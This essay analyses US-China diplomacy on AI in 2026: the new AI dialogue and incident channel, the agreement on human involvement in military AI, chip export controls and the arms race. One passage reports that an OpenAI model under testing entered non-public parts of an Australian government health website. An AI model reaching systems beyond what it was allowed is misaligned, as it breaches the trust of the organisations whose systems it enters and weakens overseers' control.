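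Chinese experts were asking for talks before Mythos appeared, so the alarm over it probably changed the American position more than the Chinese one. AI diplomacy also benefited from a wider improvement in relations, as Trump and Xi had met in South Korea in October 2025 and were planning up to four meetings in 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, handled AI alongside trade.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI but settled little else, and China's announcement gave no details of its scope. Bessent said the talks would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to groups outside any government's control. That goal would not require either government to restrain its own AI development. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but in July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly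 set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said they would reportedly take place in September.

### Two accounts of one agreement

American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). They spoke during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi began a state visit to the United States three days later.

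China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh point establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue's next exchange is in November. The ministry also said that the two countries' armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

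*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI. Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. According to the White House, both countries had agreed to use it, but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI". The difference is trivial, but the two governments will also have to agree on what counts as an "incident", which is harder and matters more.

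The United States and China announced no limits on AI development. During the visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What an alert could achieve

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. They would also have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

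Such incidents have already happened. In June 2026 a model that OpenAI was training and testing entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but a Chinese ministry that found an American model in its computers might well suspect one. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned in May that governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

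An alert helps only if the government that receives it has some reason to believe it. In a hypothetical example, one in five intrusions is a deliberate attack and the rest are accidents. The country responsible reports every accident, but it also reports half of its attacks as accidents. A report then lowers the chance that the intrusion was an attack from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent, while an unreported intrusion is certainly an attack.

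If developers notice only half of their accidents, reports follow half of the accidents and half of the attacks, so the chance of an attack is 20 per cent whether or not a report arrives. For the channel to be useful, developers must be able to detect their own accidents and, preferably, provide evidence that the other side can check, such as records of what the model did, though those records might reveal secrets. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that is not sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

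In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel, which incidents it covered or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026) had noted similar gaps in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By comparison, the 1963 hotline agreement included an annex specifying the circuits and the machines.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he acknowledged that some elements of the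 technology were harmful and needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards in July, so the two leaders disagree about global governance. They are closer on direct cooperation. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for the two countries to work together on superintelligence, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting.

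The most substantial news came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several quite different ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone choosing a target. He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. Under the last version, a general could approve an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

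Xinhua's report of the meeting includes Xi's remark about human control but not this agreement. Even if both governments accept it, neither could easily check that the other was complying. Countries can detect an atmospheric nuclear test from far away, but no instrument can detect whether an officer made a decision or merely pressed a button after a computer made it. The agreement may still hold for nuclear weapons, because each government has its own reasons to keep control of them. It is less likely to hold where machines can react much faster than people and waiting for a person could lose a battle.

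Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the main business left over from Shenzhen was trade, including tariff cuts and a truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not yet announced a separate date for the AI exchange they had promised for November.

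### Competition in the same months

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 was the best American AI chip that China could still buy, under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to develop their own.

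Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He also said that competition would not affect the military agreement. He may be right about that, but his view of the lead would be hard to reconcile with a pause, because an American pause would give Chinese developers time to catch up.

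In September, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had described a different basis for relations, saying that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", as quoted in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This principle favors the country that is behind, because the leader would give up an advantage while the follower kept working to close the gap.

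The governments also accuse each other's companies and guard their own technology. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the White House's science office alleged before the May summit that foreign actors, mainly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American AI systems. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The dispute makes it harder to share safety research, because engineers who explain how they test a model may also reveal how it works.

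In October China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models abroad, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls could do that, but they would also help China keep valuable technology from its competitors.

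### Do the two governments fear the same danger?

The United States and China come closest to agreement on misuse by terrorists and criminals. Xiao thinks the most pressing AI risks are those that cross borders, such as cyber and biological weapons reaching groups outside government control. Bessent gave much the same reason for the talks in May. Such groups are a common enemy in the ordinary sense, and governments can oppose them without restraining their own laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way to keep nuclear weapons from other countries.

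Chinese experts also write about loss of control. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations warned that it could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other crises, and argued that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead a global response. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua both want the two countries to discuss loss of control, among other subjects. Cai also describes a security dilemma much like Hamilton's, in which each country seeks safety through technological advantage and both may end up less secure.

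American officials have been less consistent. Bessent wants to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", but *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. According to Berkowitz, Trump has described victory over China as his chief concern in AI. If Trump believes what he says, the two countries resemble the case in the race models where one state sees little danger and even a worried rival therefore has no reason to hold back.

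These statements are weak evidence that China is the more worried of the two rivals. The experts do not speak for their government, and scholars who publish on AI cooperation in the week of a summit are likely to be those who favour it. Xi's calls for human control are closer to official policy, but in Xinhua's report of his remarks in Shenzhen, he did not offer to slow China's own developers. He could sincerely want AI to stay under human control and still want China to build the most powerful version first.

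Each side also has reasons for talking that are unrelated to a shared danger. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. In May, China was trying to prevent new American tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026). Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the advantage. Cai warned that China would not passively accept risk-assessment rules written by the United States alone. A Soviet adviser raised the same objection in 1946, predicting that an international atomic authority would be American in practice.

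### What kind of cooperation is this?

The two governments have mostly agreed to share information. The dialogue lets officials exchange views and perhaps testing methods, and the incident channel lets them exchange warnings. Either government could stop taking part at any time without losing any protection except the information.

The statements on human control are closer to arms control, because they concern how countries may use weapons. But they don't limit what either country may build, and they don't include inspections or penalties. Sun has suggested that the two countries strengthen the 2024 statement by turning it into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks, agreeing on red lines, and bringing in Britain, France and Russia. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

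No agreement so far creates a common authority over AI. Xi's proposed rules and standards might lead to one if an international body enforced them, but Trump has rejected global rules. The United States went further in 1946, when it offered to put atomic energy under an international authority.

The United States and China are not discussing political union. The Chinese list from September mentions that the two countries were allies in the Second World War against a common enemy, Japan. That alliance did not last long after Japan's defeat. The Communists won China's civil war in 1949, and by the end of 1950 Chinese and American soldiers were fighting each other in Korea.

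### A first step or a substitute for restraint

Supporters of the talks regard modest agreements as the only realistic way to begin. Xiao calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrow topics on which the two countries' interests overlap. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency arises. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable than a friendship between two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That would be useful because Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen, that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", covers only the time that both men are in power.

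The Cold War gives this view some support, since the hotline and the test ban treaty both followed within a year of the Cuban crisis. But the superpowers had been negotiating about nuclear tests since the 1950s, so the hotline did not lead to the treaty. Progress on AI has also been slow. In the two years after the Lima statement, the two governments moved from nuclear weapons to a broader principle that only one of them had described in public, while AI advanced much further than diplomacy did.

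On a less favourable reading, the talks let both governments appear responsible while they race. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Leaders can still cite the dialogue when voters or scientists ask what they are doing about the danger. A working alert system might also make racing seem safer than it is.

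This criticism is right about what the agreements leave out, but the word "substitute" implies that the governments would otherwise have restrained themselves, and there is little sign that they would have. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails at the summit that created the channel, and the United States had been restricting chip exports since 2022, long before the talks resumed. A channel that prevents one accident from becoming a war would be worth having even if the race continued. The first-step view would have better support if one of the governments agreed to accept something it would rather avoid, such as inspections of its data centres or a delay in releasing a powerful model. By early December 2026 they had announced no such agreement.
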